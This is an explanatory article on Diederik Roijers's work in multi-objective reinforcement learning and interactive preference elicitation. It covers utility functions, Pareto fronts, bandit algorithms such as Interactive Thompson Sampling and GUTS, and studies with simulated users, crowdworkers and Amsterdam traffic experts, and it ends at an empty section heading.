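# Diederik Roijers on interactive preference elicitation in multi-objective learning

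## Decisions with several objectives and a user whose preferences are unknown

Multi-objective decision making is a branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choices in which several things matter and no option is best in all of them. Within it, interactive preference elicitation uses algorithms that learn what a particular person wants by asking them short questions. Diederik Roijers, an AI researcher, works on both. He received his doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in May 2016 with the thesis *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning*, and later held posts at Oxford, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), according to the VUB AI Lab's biography *Diederik Roijers*. A 2026 VUB notice of a doctoral defence lists him under both that university and the City of Amsterdam.

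The VUB AI Lab's *Multi-Objective Decision Making with Guarantees*, which describes a project that began in October 2016, uses traffic lights as an example. In a city of about a million people, the traffic light settings affect how long people wait and how much the traffic pollutes, and no setting minimises both. Each of these quantities is an objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers simulate four plans and calculate the percentage by which each would cut waiting time and pollution compared with the present settings.

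| Plan | Cut in waiting time (%) | Cut in pollution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 20 |
| D | 8 | 7 |

A plan's value vector lists its expected result on each objective, so plan A's is (20, 2). An option is Pareto-dominated when another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Plan D is Pareto-dominated because plan B is better on both objectives, so nobody who wants less waiting and less pollution has a reason to pick D. None of the other three plans is dominated, and their value vectors form the Pareto front.

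The best of the three plans depends on the user. Roijers and his co-authors represent a user's preferences by a utility function *u*, which turns a value vector into a single number measuring how strongly the user prefers it. The simplest utility function is linear, a weighted sum of the objectives. A user who puts a weight of 0.7 on waiting time and 0.3 on pollution gets a utility of 14.6 from plan A, 9 from B and 7.4 from C. Another user may want balance and judge a plan by the product of its two cuts, which gives 40 each for A and C and 81 for B. No weighted sum can reproduce the second user's choice, because with weights that add up to one, B always gets 9 and the better of A and C gets at least 11.

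### The argument against fixing weights in advance

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most work in the field merges the objectives into one reward before the learning starts. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, with Roijers as last author, describe the usual process in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). Engineers assign a number to each important event, such as a large penalty for a flood at a reservoir, then train the agent, look at what it does, and change the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable.

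Roijers objects to combining the objectives beforehand. In the abstract of a seminar he gave in March 2017, which the University of Oxford posted as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2017), he wrote that this is "error-prone" and makes people define hypothetical preferences "before being able to look at the actually available alternatives". His co-authored papers give the intermediate steps of this argument.

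The argument starts from the claim that people are bad at judging hypothetical trade-offs. Weights set an exchange rate between objectives, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 commit the user to valuing one percentage point of waiting time at two and a third points of pollution, whatever the starting level of either. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) argue that few people can state such a rate with confidence. They imagine a new train line that would speed up a transport system but spoil a beautiful view, and a planner who cannot put a number on the lost beauty. Stating a rate is harder still when the planner is a committee whose members want different things. The survey offers no experiment on this point and relies instead on decision analysis, where the standard practice is to show people the alternatives before asking what they prefer.

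The next claim is that a wrong weighting yields a wrong policy (the rule by which an agent acts), often without anyone noticing. Results do not change in proportion to the weights. In the traffic example, raising the weight on waiting time from 0.51 to 0.9 changes nothing, since plan A wins throughout, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the choice to plan C. Engineers who try only a few weightings see only a few policies, and Hayes and colleagues point out that the one they accept may be arbitrarily far from the best. They give the example of controlling a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and with little loss of torque. One research team combined both aims into a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study compared policies from several utility functions, and some were better than those in the original work. This is a single case, but it shows that an acceptable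 policy can be worse than others that were available.

The remaining premise is that people choose better when they can compare actual options. Someone who sees the table above learns that plan B gives up more than half of the possible cut in waiting time, and can decide whether that is too much. Roijers concludes in his abstract that choosing this way "typically leads to a more well-informed decision". Hayes and colleagues add that whoever sets the weights makes the trade-off, and that for a reservoir this should be the government, not the engineers.

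Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, takes a well-known opposing position. His reward hypothesis is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Roijers and colleagues accept a good deal of this in their survey. One could price the spoiled view by the fall in nearby house prices, and money is the natural single reward for a financial trading agent. But somebody must first write down the utility function, then build a single-objective problem whose rewards add up to that utility. A non-linear utility function can make the second step fail even when everyone knows the function exactly. For the user who multiplies, running plan A one day and plan C the next gives daily products that sum to 80, whereas the product of the two-day totals, 22 and 22, is 484. Standard learning methods don't fit this case because they rely on rewards that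 add up.

### Compute, select, execute

The survey also describes what Roijers and his co-authors call the utility-based approach. Its goal is to maximise the user's utility, and the set of options worth keeping depends on what one knows about the user and which policies the user will allow. Many papers in the field instead assume that the solution to a multi-objective problem is the Pareto front. If the user's utility is linear, plans A and C are enough. If all one knows is that more is better on each objective, B has to stay in as well. If the user also accepts a policy that picks A or C at random with equal probability, B drops out again, because the mixture averages (11, 11) and dominates B. Such a mixture suits someone who cares about the average over many days, but not someone who wants every day to be balanced.

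A coverage set contains a best option for every user one's assumptions permit. It is central to what the survey calls the decision support scenario. First, a planning or learning algorithm computes the coverage set. Then the user selects an option from it, with or without the help of an algorithm that asks questions. Finally, the system executes the selected policy. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) observe that research had concentrated on computing the coverage set and typically left open how the user should select from it. They tested methods for this selection on problems including traffic regulation in Amsterdam. They showed the user only achievable options, since impossible ones could bias the answers, raise false hopes and waste questions.

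This scheme answers the objection to fixed weights but has two drawbacks. First, the algorithm has to compute the whole set, including the large part that this user will never want. The set can be infinite, and the main question of Roijers's Oxford talk was how anyone should choose from an infinite set. Second, the scheme counts only the quality of the policy finally selected and ignores all rewards earned during learning. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) object to this with the example of an agent that learns how best to deploy ambulances, where response time, fuel cost and the drivers' stress all matter. The ambulances may well be on the road while the agent is still learning, and a slow response then is as bad for the patient as one afterwards.

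In the interactive scheme, learning and selection happen together. The agent tries an option, sees the result, occasionally asks the user a question, and uses the answers to decide what to try next. If early answers show that the user cares mostly about waiting time, the agent can stop spending days on plan C without ever estimating it accurately. The VUB AI Lab expected this to be most useful when computation time is short. However, a finished coverage set serves any user, even one whose preferences change, while an agent that stopped trying plan C would have to go back and learn about it.

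### Bandits and user regret

Roijers and his co-authors study the interactive scheme mainly in a deliberately simple setting, the multi-objective multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, define it as a finite set of options, the arms, each with its own probability distribution over reward vectors. The agent does not know these distributions. At every time step it pulls one arm and receives a noisy reward for each objective, so it must pull an arm many times to estimate that arm's mean vector **μ**. Pulling an arm has no effect on later choices, so the agent does not need to plan ahead, and the setting isolates the problem of learning about the arms and the user.

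The measure of success is user regret, the total utility lost by not having picked the user's best arm every time. Over *T* time steps its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(u(\boldsymbol{\mu}^{*}) - u(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{a(t)})\Big)\right]$$

where *a*(*t*) is the arm pulled at time *t* and **μ**\* is the mean vector of the arm with the highest utility. For the user who multiplies, each day under plan A adds 81 − 40 = 41 to the regret, and a day under plan B adds nothing. An agent that never learns piles up regret in proportion to *T*. For one that settles on the right arm the curve flattens, and researchers then call the regret sub-linear.

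The formula applies *u* to an arm's average result rather than to each day's outcome, so it fits users who care about how an option performs in the long run. It also treats every pull separately, so an agent that alternated between A and C would get no credit for its overall balance, even though this user would rate an average of (11, 11) above plan B. No one can compute regret for a real person, because *u* is hidden, so experimenters measure it on simulated users, which are programs that answer questions using a utility function the experimenters chose.

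To keep regret low, an agent must try uncertain arms often enough to learn about them, but not much more often than that. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a standard way to strike this balance when there is one objective. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward. At each step it draws one value from each distribution, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and uses the reward to update that arm's distribution. An arm the agent knows little about has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest and the agent tries it. As evidence builds up, the distributions narrow and the agent pulls poor arms less and less. With several objectives the draws are vectors, and the agent can't pick the highest without some idea of *u*. Interactive Thompson Sampling, which Roijers, Luisa Zintgraf and Ann Nowé published in 2017, was their first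 attempt to learn about *u* by asking the user.

### What the algorithms ask, and what they assume about the user

The queries in this work are comparisons, in which the user sees two value vectors and says which is better. Zintgraf and colleagues chose these over scores, although a score would seem to carry more information because it also shows by how much one option beats another. Their reasons are that people find numbers an unnatural way to express a preference (their example is liking a film "0.4 much") and that a person's scores drift with mood, which may depend on something as trivial as the weather. Comparisons are easier to make and tend to stay the same over time. They cite earlier research on how people give ratings to support these claims.

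Comparisons can still reveal something about distances, thanks to the way these papers model mistakes. The user is supposed to have a true utility for each vector but to perceive it with a random error, drawn afresh from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors are independent, the probability that the user prefers **v** to **v**′ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{u(\mathbf{v}) - u(\mathbf{v}')}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

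where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two equally good options split the answers evenly. When the gap in utility equals σ, the user picks the better option about 76% of the time, and at three times σ about 98%. Wavering answers therefore suggest that two options are close.

This model and the algorithms built on it rest on three assumptions about the user. One is that the user has a utility function that doesn't change over time or with the options available. That seems a fair approximation for a single person making one decision. It is less plausible for the committee in the survey's example, because a group that votes can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no utility function fits such a cycle. The assumption is also in tension with Hayes and colleagues, who list people changing their minds among the reasons for keeping objectives separate.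 An algorithm that assumes a fixed *u* cannot distinguish a change of mind from a mistake.

The papers also assume that utility increases in every objective. This is the mildest of the assumptions, and Roijers and colleagues treat it as part of the meaning of "objective" in the 2021 bandit paper. It lets an algorithm discard plan D without asking the user.

Finally, any errors in the user's answers must be random, so that they average out as the answers accumulate. If the user has a lasting bias, such as always leaning towards the option on the left or overestimating the benefit of "20% less waiting", more questions will only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong utility function.

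## Learning about the options and the user at the same time

An agent in the interactive scheme does not initially know what each arm delivers or what the user wants. Interactive Thompson Sampling (ITS), the 2017 algorithm of Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé, represents both unknowns with probability distributions. It updates its distribution over each arm's mean reward vector after every pull and its distribution over the user's weights after every answer. ITS assumes linear utility, so an arm with mean vector **μ** has utility **w** · **μ**, where the weights in **w** are positive and add up to one. It learns the weights by Bayesian logistic regression, which models the probability of an answer as an S-shaped function of the difference in utility and gives a distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate.

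### Interactive Thompson Sampling and umap-UCB

At each time step, ITS does the following:

1. It draws two imaginary worlds from its current distributions. A world consists of one plausible mean vector for every arm and one plausible set of weights.
2. It calculates which arm has the highest utility in each world.
3. If the two worlds have different best arms, it shows the user the winning vector from each and asks which is better.
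4. It pulls the arm that is best in the first world and records the rewards.

Suppose an agent has tried traffic plans A, B and C for a few days and draws these two worlds (the numbers are invented).

| World | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Weights (waiting, pollution) | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (18, 3) | (10, 8) | (3, 19) | 0.6, 0.4 | A, with utility 12.0 |
| 2 | (21, 1) | (8, 10) | (1, 22) | 0.4, 0.6 | C, with utility 13.6 |

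The agent asks the user to choose between (18, 3) and (1, 22), then runs plan A for the day. If the user picks (18, 3), weights such as 0.4 and 0.6 become less probable and will appear less often in later draws. The agent uses the first world for ordinary Thompson sampling and the second only to decide whether a question is worthwhile. As the distributions narrow, the two worlds agree more often, so the agent asks questions less often.

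The agent can stop asking long before it has precise estimates of the weights. Since plan A wins at any weight above 0.5 on waiting time, an agent that can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.8 still chooses the best plan. Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé note that umap-UCB, the alternative algorithm they proposed alongside ITS, can likewise have zero regret with the wrong weights, provided those weights lead to the right arm.

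The name umap-UCB refers to two techniques. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a standard alternative to Thompson sampling. A UCB agent adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward, larger for arms it has pulled less often, and pulls the arm with the highest total. MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the single most probable set of weights given the user's answers and a prior (the assumptions made before the user answers anything). So umap-UCB accounts for uncertainty about the arms but uses only one estimate of the user's weights. In simulations, ITS did better than umap-UCB, and both had regret close to that of their baselines, which were plain Thompson sampling and plain UCB with the true weights supplied from the start.

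Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé also report a failure in a footnote. They tried umap-UCB with maximum-likelihood estimation, which has no prior and simply looks for the weights that make the answers most probable. Suppose the user's only answer so far is that (20, 2) is better than (9, 9). Logistic regression gives this answer the probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(11w_1-7w_2)}}$$

which keeps rising towards one as *w*₁ grows. No finite weight is the best fit, and the estimate runs off towards infinity. In their experiments the algorithm put practically all the weight on one objective after a few answers and never asked the user anything again. Since only further answers could have corrected the mistake, it was permanent. A reasonable prior prevents this by making extreme weights improbable until there is real evidence for them.

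### GUTS and the Gaussian-process model of utility

A linear utility function cannot represent a user who judges a traffic plan by the product of its two cuts. To serve such users, Roijers and colleagues developed Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS), which they presented at a workshop in 2018 and in revised form at a conference in 2020. Like ITS, GUTS uses sampling, but it samples from a distribution over whole utility functions instead of a distribution over weights.

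That distribution is a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that gives an estimated utility and an uncertainty at every value vector. A formula known as the kernel determines how far an answer about one vector carries over to others. GUTS uses

$$k(\boldsymbol{\mu},\boldsymbol{\mu}')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}-\boldsymbol{\mu}'\rVert^2}{2\varphi}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter φ sets how quickly it falls. Before the first question, the model's estimate is zero everywhere. When the user prefers one vector to another, the estimate rises around the preferred vector and drops around the other, and the uncertainty shrinks near both. Comparisons don't allow an exact update, so the algorithm relies on a standard approximation. It also never has to draw a complete function, because it needs utilities only for the handful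 of vectors under consideration.

The 2018 title slightly overstates the method's scope with "any utility function", because using this kernel means assuming that utility changes gradually. If a user considers a plan worthless unless it cuts pollution by at least 5%, their utility function jumps at 5%. The model would smooth out that jump until it had answers about plans just below and just above the threshold.

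GUTS has several features that spare the user pointless questions. The first relies on the assumption that more of any objective is better. Roijers and colleagues could not build this assumption into a Gaussian process that learns from comparisons, so they enforce it outside the model. After drawing a mean vector for each arm, GUTS removes every arm that is Pareto-dominated in that draw, so the user never has to choose between a vector and one that is plainly better. This enforces the assumption only partly, because the sampled utility function may still slope downwards somewhere between the remaining arms.

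GUTS also samples the arms' mean rewards only once per step and pairs that sample with two sampled utility functions. ITS samples the mean rewards twice, so its two samples can favor different arms even when the user's weights are known exactly. ITS then asks the user a question, although only more pulls can resolve the difference. With a single sample of the mean rewards, the two utility functions can favor different arms only because of uncertainty about the user. Roijers and colleagues ran GUTS with both sampling schemes, and the single sample gave the same regret with fewer questions.

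Before it asks the user a question, GUTS checks that the results of the two arms differ by more than chance. It runs Hotelling's *T*² test, the counterpart of the *t*-test for several measurements at once, on all the rewards recorded for both arms, and asks only if the *p*-value is 0.01 or lower. This limits questions in the early rounds, when the vectors are mostly noise. The test assumes normally distributed rewards. For other distributions, Roijers and colleagues advised in 2018 using another test, or omitting the test and accepting some unnecessary early questions. In the simulations, the test slightly reduced the number of questions without increasing regret.

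The last device is a countdown, the number of pulls that must pass after one question before the next. It represents a user who is busy or slow to reply. With a countdown of 3, the user faces at most one question in every four pulls. (In a 2024 paper on finding a user's best arm, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, Roijers among them, plan the timing of questions instead of fixing it.)

GUTS shows the user vectors drawn from its current distributions rather than measured averages, so an early question may concern a result that no arm can deliver. The answer is still informative because, in the model, the user's utility function does not depend on which arms exist. This assumption is more doubtful with real people, since Zintgraf and colleagues worry that impossible options bias their answers.

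### A problem that no weighted sum can solve

To test whether the Gaussian process was worth using, Roijers and colleagues built a bandit with two objectives and five arms, whose mean vectors are (0, 0.8), (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). The arms (0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0) are Pareto-dominated, which leaves two lopsided arms and a balanced one. The simulated user's utility is 6.25 times the product of the objectives, with negative values counted as zero, so the balanced arm has utility 1 and each lopsided arm has 0.5625.

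The balanced arm never has the highest weighted sum. If *w* is the weight on the first objective, (0.4, 0.4) always scores 0.4, while (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.1 + 0.8*w* and (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.9 − 0.8*w*. The last two scores add up to 1, so one of them is always at least 0.5.

Asking more questions cannot help ITS here. Under a linear model, preferring (0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9) implies a *w* above 0.625, but the same user also prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1), which implies a *w* below 0.375. ITS can only treat the contradiction as errors in the user's answers and fit a compromise, and every compromise leads it to a lopsided arm, which adds 0.4375 to its regret at each pull. In the simulation, the regret of ITS did not become sub-linear, while that of GUTS flattened out. With a countdown of 0, the regret of GUTS stayed close to that of the known-utility baseline, here Thompson sampling with the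 true utility function. Longer countdowns slowed the learning but did not stop it.

A variant with the same five mean vectors is set in organic farming, where a grower wants to attract two insect species that prey on pests. Utility is the smaller of the two means, so the balanced arm has a utility of 0.4 and the lopsided arms 0.1. The rewards follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts and has a variance equal to its mean, so the balanced arm has a variance of 0.4 per objective, eighty times the 0.005 of the original problem. Over 30 trials, GUTS again had sub-linear regret and asked fewer questions than ITS even without a countdown.

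### Twenty arms, more objectives and unreliable answers

The five-arm problem was designed to make linear methods fail. For a broader test, Roijers and colleagues generated 30 random bandits with 20 arms and two objectives, and gave each simulated user a random polynomial utility function of degree three. The users made small errors, about 2% of the best arm's utility. After 1,500 pulls, GUTS with a countdown of 0 had accumulated only 5.8% more regret than the baseline that knew the utility function, even though GUTS had to learn it from scratch.

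Countdowns raised the price, as the results after 500 pulls show.

| Countdown | Extra regret over the known-utility baseline | Questions, as a share of those at countdown 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 38.8% | 45.4% |

Raising the countdown from 5 to 20 cut the number of questions by 42% and increased the regret by 17%. Roijers and colleagues suspect that each answer is more useful after a longer wait, because the agent has learned more about the arms by then.

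The shares also indicate how many questions the user has to answer. A countdown of 20 allows at most 23 questions in 500 pulls. If that is 45.4% of the number at countdown 0, then GUTS asked at most about 50 questions when it could ask at every pull. Answering 50 comparisons would be tedious for a person, but feasible. The 2018 version, which still drew the arms twice, asked only 14.6% as many questions at countdown 20 as at countdown 0, so its maximum was nearly 160. Both figures are rough, and the 2018 figure is based on only five random bandits, but they fit the finding that drawing the arms only once saves questions.

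With four and six objectives, at a countdown of 10, the regret curves flattened less and the gap to the baseline widened. The space of possible value vectors grows quickly with each added objective, so each answer covers a smaller part of it. The baseline does not have this problem because it already knows the utility function, but it was still erratic with six objectives. In some runs the utility function was steeper around a poor arm than around the best one, so small errors in the poor arm's estimated results caused large errors in its utility. Non-linear utility therefore makes a bandit problem harder even when the agent does not have to learn the utility function.

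In the noise tests, the random users' utilities ranged from about 1 for the worst arm to 5 for the best, and the errors in their answers were 2%, 10% or 20% of the best arm's utility. The regret curves for 2% and 10% were nearly the same. At 20%, regret and the number of questions both jumped partway through, because in many runs a string of wrong answers pushed GUTS towards an inferior arm. If these percentages are standard deviations, a user comparing two options half a point apart picks the worse one about 24% of the time at the 10% level and 36% at the 20% level, so GUTS tolerates a good deal of error before its performance drops. In 2018 Roijers and colleagues reported that noise threw off three runs, two of which recovered, and called the algorithm robust to different levels of noise. By 2020 they limited the claim to "reasonable levels".

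All the users in these tests were simulated. They had smooth utility functions, which suit the kernel, and they made independent random errors, as the model assumes. The tests therefore show that GUTS works when its assumptions hold. Roijers and colleagues left it to future work to test GUTS on real-world problems and to develop an interface through which people could answer.

They also acknowledge that scoring an arm by its average result is a limitation. In the insect problem, the balanced arm is scored on its mean of 0.4 for each objective, but both species appear together in only about 11% of draws. A grower who needs both predators in the same season would find the arm much less attractive than its score suggests.

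### Regret guarantees in later work

GUTS has no regret bound, which is a proof that an algorithm's regret cannot grow faster than a stated rate on any problem of a given kind. Gaussian processes make such a proof hard, and in 2018 Roijers and colleagues judged that being able to fit any utility function was worth going without one. Their regret curves flattened on the bandits they generated, but the curves might differ for other kinds of arms or users.

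Part of the difficulty is that errors in the estimates of the arms can change which arm the user would choose. *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization* (2017) introduces a "preference radius" to describe how large these errors can be without changing the choice, and uses it to analyse Thompson sampling with several objectives. In the five-arm problem, for example, the agent could underestimate the balanced arm by just under 0.1 on both objectives and still rank it first, because 6.25 × 0.3 × 0.3 is exactly 0.5625. An analysis of GUTS would also have to handle errors about the utility function.

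Park, Ann and Oh (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Multi-Objective Linear Contextual Bandit*, proved a bound for a different task. In their setting, a list of *d* features describes each arm, and the expected reward on each objective is a weighted sum of those features. The Pareto regret of their algorithm, MOL-TS, grows at most in proportion to *d*^{3/2}√*T*, apart from logarithmic factors. Pareto regret measures how far an arm falls short of the Pareto front, so it treats every arm on the front as equally good, whatever the user prefers. In the five-arm problem, an agent that always pulled (0.9, 0.1) would have no Pareto regret, but its user regret would grow by 0.4375 with every pull. The bound limits the regret from pulling dominated arms, but it does not show whether the agent will find the arm that a particular user wants.

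*Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) presents MO-PQUCB, an algorithm that serves *N* users, each with an unknown set of weights. Cao, Shi and Shroff prove that its total regret grows at most in proportion to *N*√(*T* log *T*). The best rate in their earlier work was *N*√*T* log *T*. Users volunteer the objectives that matter most to them, as in a request for a "cheap and clean hotel", and the algorithm treats each request as a noisy ranking of the objectives.

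Cao and colleagues also proved that an agent relying on such rankings alone will have linear regret for some users. In their model, the probability of a ranking depends only on the differences between weights, so a user with weights of 1 and 0 and another with weights of 3 and 2 are equally likely to give any particular ranking. But if they are offered arms with means (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6), the first user prefers (0.9, 0.1), by 0.9 to 0.6, and the second prefers (0.6, 0.6), by 3.0 to 2.9. ITS avoids this problem because its weights must add up to one and its users compare whole value vectors instead of naming objectives.

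MO-PQUCB avoids this problem by observing a numerical utility after every pull, such as a guest's overall rating of a hotel. Zintgraf and colleagues rejected this kind of score because it drifts with mood. The proof allows a user's weights to fluctuate from round to round, but only randomly around a fixed mean. It also requires linear utility, so it doesn't cover a user whose utility multiplies the objectives. Cao and colleagues do, however, quantify the effect of unreliable rankings. If a fraction ε of the rankings is corrupted, a modified version of the algorithm has additional regret of order *N*√(ε*T*) log *T*. They also proved that no method can recover the weights from rankings alone once about half are corrupt. For GUTS, the only comparable evidence is the simulation in which it coped with 10% noise and faltered at 20%.

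## Which questions to ask people, and when

ITS and GUTS use only pairwise comparisons, but a person can instead rank several options. An algorithm can also time each question for when the answer is most useful, or the person can say, without being asked, which objective should improve.

### Comparing, ranking and sorting

Zintgraf and colleagues studied the form of the question in the decision support scenario. Their system has to learn only about the user, whose utility it models with a Gaussian process. At each step it shows the option with the largest expected improvement, which is the amount by which that option might beat the best one so far, averaged over everything the model considers possible. The user then relates the new option to the earlier ones through one of four types of query:

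- Pairwise: the user compares the new option with the winner of the previous comparison.
- Ranking: the user keeps an ordered list and inserts the new option at the right place.
- Clustering: the user picks a single best option and sorts the rest into groups, such as good and bad.
- Top-rank: the user ranks the best few options, for example three, and leaves all others in one unordered group.

These types of question differ in how much the system learns about options other than the favourite. If the user likes the first of seven options best, that option wins all six pairwise comparisons, and the system never learns how the other six compare with each other. A ranking also yields six comparisons, between neighbours on the list, but these put all seven options in order. Clustering gives a cruder order but more comparisons. With one favourite, three good options and three bad ones, the favourite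 beats each good option and each good option beats each bad one, which makes 3 + 3 × 3 = 12 comparisons.

In simulations with five objectives and 100 runs, pairwise queries led to options with lower utility than the other query types did after the same number of queries. The gap was widest when the users' answers contained large errors. Ranking generally did best, though with large errors its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant. Zintgraf and colleagues believe that learning more about the whole utility function, including the region of poor options, helps the system choose what to show next. Their simulation may also have favored ranking, because the simulated user judged every option on the list again at each step, with new random errors, so a misplaced option could later move to its proper place. A person who only adds the newest option to the list does not judge the others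 again.

The same simulations tested two ways of building in the assumption that more of every objective is better. In one, the Gaussian process starts from an equally weighted sum of the objectives instead of from zero. In the other, the system adds comparisons that the user never sees, in which each option loses to an imaginary option with the best value on every objective and beats one with the worst. The system found good options sooner when it started from equal weights, but keeping those weights throughout eventually gave worse results than starting from zero. The best combination used both methods and dropped the equal weights after the first few queries.

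Zintgraf and colleagues then tried three of the query types on 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants chose among job offers that differed in salary, length of probation and days of work from home, and had one minute for each query type. Each participant answered for a person whose utility function the researchers had described in simple words, rather than giving their own preferences. This let the researchers calculate how good the chosen offers were.

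Most participants would want ranking in a decision-making tool, even though they rated it as too much effort slightly more often and felt the system understood them best when they answered pairwise queries. Clustering was the least popular, although Zintgraf and colleagues had expected it to be the easiest. In one minute, participants answered about 15 pairwise queries but only 8 to 10 of the other types. They reached similar utility with all three, so ranking's advantage in simulation did not appear with people. The job offers had only three attributes, and the methods might have differed more on a larger problem. The study also cannot show whether looking at real options helps people work out what they want, because participants used preferences they had been given.

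### Two traffic experts in Amsterdam

The third test used simulated results for 256 settings of the traffic lights in one of Amsterdam's busiest areas during two hours of rush hour. The 11 objectives measured delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. Removing the Pareto-dominated settings left 75. Two experts from the municipality searched these for the best one, first with one query type and then with the other, and stopped when they were satisfied.

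| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First method used | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22 | 20 |
| Time for pairwise (min:s) | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Ranking queries | 8 | 12 |
| Time for ranking (min:s) | 1:43 | 6:14 |

Both experts called the system useful and preferred ranking, because it made the settings easier to compare. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different ones with pairwise queries, so at least one of them must have reached a different setting with each method.

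The agreement is unlikely to be pure luck, since two random picks from 75 settings would match only once in 75 times. But the two professionals come from the same municipality and may share a view of good traffic control, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that ranking is more accurate. Nobody knows either expert's true utility function, so the test cannot establish which answers were better. The times are just as hard to interpret, because each expert spent longer on whichever method came first, and with only one person per order, the effects of practice cannot be separated from personal habits. The test shows that experts can use such a tool on a problem with 11 objectives, but it gives very little reason to prefer one query type over another.

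Later work on a different task supports judging several options at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work judged the behaviour of robots. They gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with an interactive display of groups than with pairs. This is consistent with the slower rankings in the job study, because a single judgment about a group can supply several preferences.

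### When to ask

The traffic experts chose among settings whose results were already available. An agent that is still learning what rewards its arms give must also decide when to ask people questions.

Reymond and colleagues study this problem with a fixed number of pulls and a fixed number of questions. They judge the agent only by whether it identifies the user's best arm at the end. They don't penalize poor pulls along the way, so the goal differs from keeping user regret low. They first compared simple schedules on random bandits with two objectives and simulated users with linear utility.

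| Schedule | Runs that found the best arm |
|---|---|
| Equal pulls for every arm, then all questions | 67.0% |
| Targeted pulls, then all questions | 67.8% |
| All questions, then targeted pulls | 72.7% |
| Questions spread evenly among the pulls | 75.1% |
| Known-utility baseline | 83.3% |

An agent that leaves all questions to the end has to estimate every undominated arm accurately, and it did barely better than one that pulled all arms equally often. Asking everything first works better, even though the vectors in the questions are then almost random, because the answers rule out many possible weights and let the agent concentrate its pulls on the arms that remain attractive. Spreading the questions out gives some of the advantages of both approaches.

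Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning (MCBUL), the algorithm that Reymond and colleagues propose, has no fixed schedule. Before every step it simulates a large number of possible futures and compares what happens when the next action is a question with what happens when it is a pull of a particular arm. One simulated future runs like this:

1. MCBUL draws an imaginary bandit from its current beliefs, with a reward distribution for each arm and a set of weights for the user.
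2. It takes a first action and continues with further pulls and questions until both budgets run out. The imaginary arms supply the rewards, and the imaginary user supplies the answers.
3. It updates a copy of its beliefs after each action, as it would in reality.
4. It gives the future a score of 1 if the final beliefs identify the imaginary bandit's best arm, and 0 if they do not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that MCBUL ends up choosing the right arm in 71% of simulated futures that begin with a question and 74% of those that begin with a pull of the second arm. It then pulls the second arm, records the real reward and starts again. MCBUL uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of actions more often than unpromising ones.

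A second version replaces the score of 0 or 1 with a measure of confidence. It samples arms and weights from the final beliefs 1,000 times and records the share of samples won by the most frequent winner. This takes more computation, but it gave similar results with about a tenth as many simulated futures. In a separate test on 30 bandits, with 100,000 futures per decision, it found the best arm in 78.4% of runs, compared with 74.5% when the questions were spread evenly and 85.3% for the known-utility baseline. Planning the timing thus closed a little over a third of the gap between the even schedule and the baseline. It also beat the even schedule on all 30 bandits.

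(The description of the set-up mentions only 30 bandits, while the caption to the comparison of schedules gives 10,000. The larger number fits that comparison better, because the even schedule won on 86.38% of the bandits, a share that 30 bandits cannot produce.)

The gain requires a lot of computation, which increases with the number of arms and objectives. Reymond and colleagues tested MCBUL only with linear utility and suggest extending it with a Gaussian process. The method also assumes that every moment is equally convenient for the user. It limits only the total number of questions, so the user may get several in a row, whereas GUTS can enforce a pause between them.

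When the number of questions is fixed in advance, the last few may not be worth asking. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) points out that comparing every pair among 15 alternatives takes 105 judgments, far more than someone needs to find the best one. In its simulations, a rule that stopped once the remaining uncertainty was within a set tolerance saved many questions, provided that the working model behind the rule was reasonably well calibrated. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Decision Support in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025) present a method that instead asks a few pairwise questions and then gives the user a short menu of good options, so the final choice does not depend on the model alone.

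### A route planner that lets the user steer

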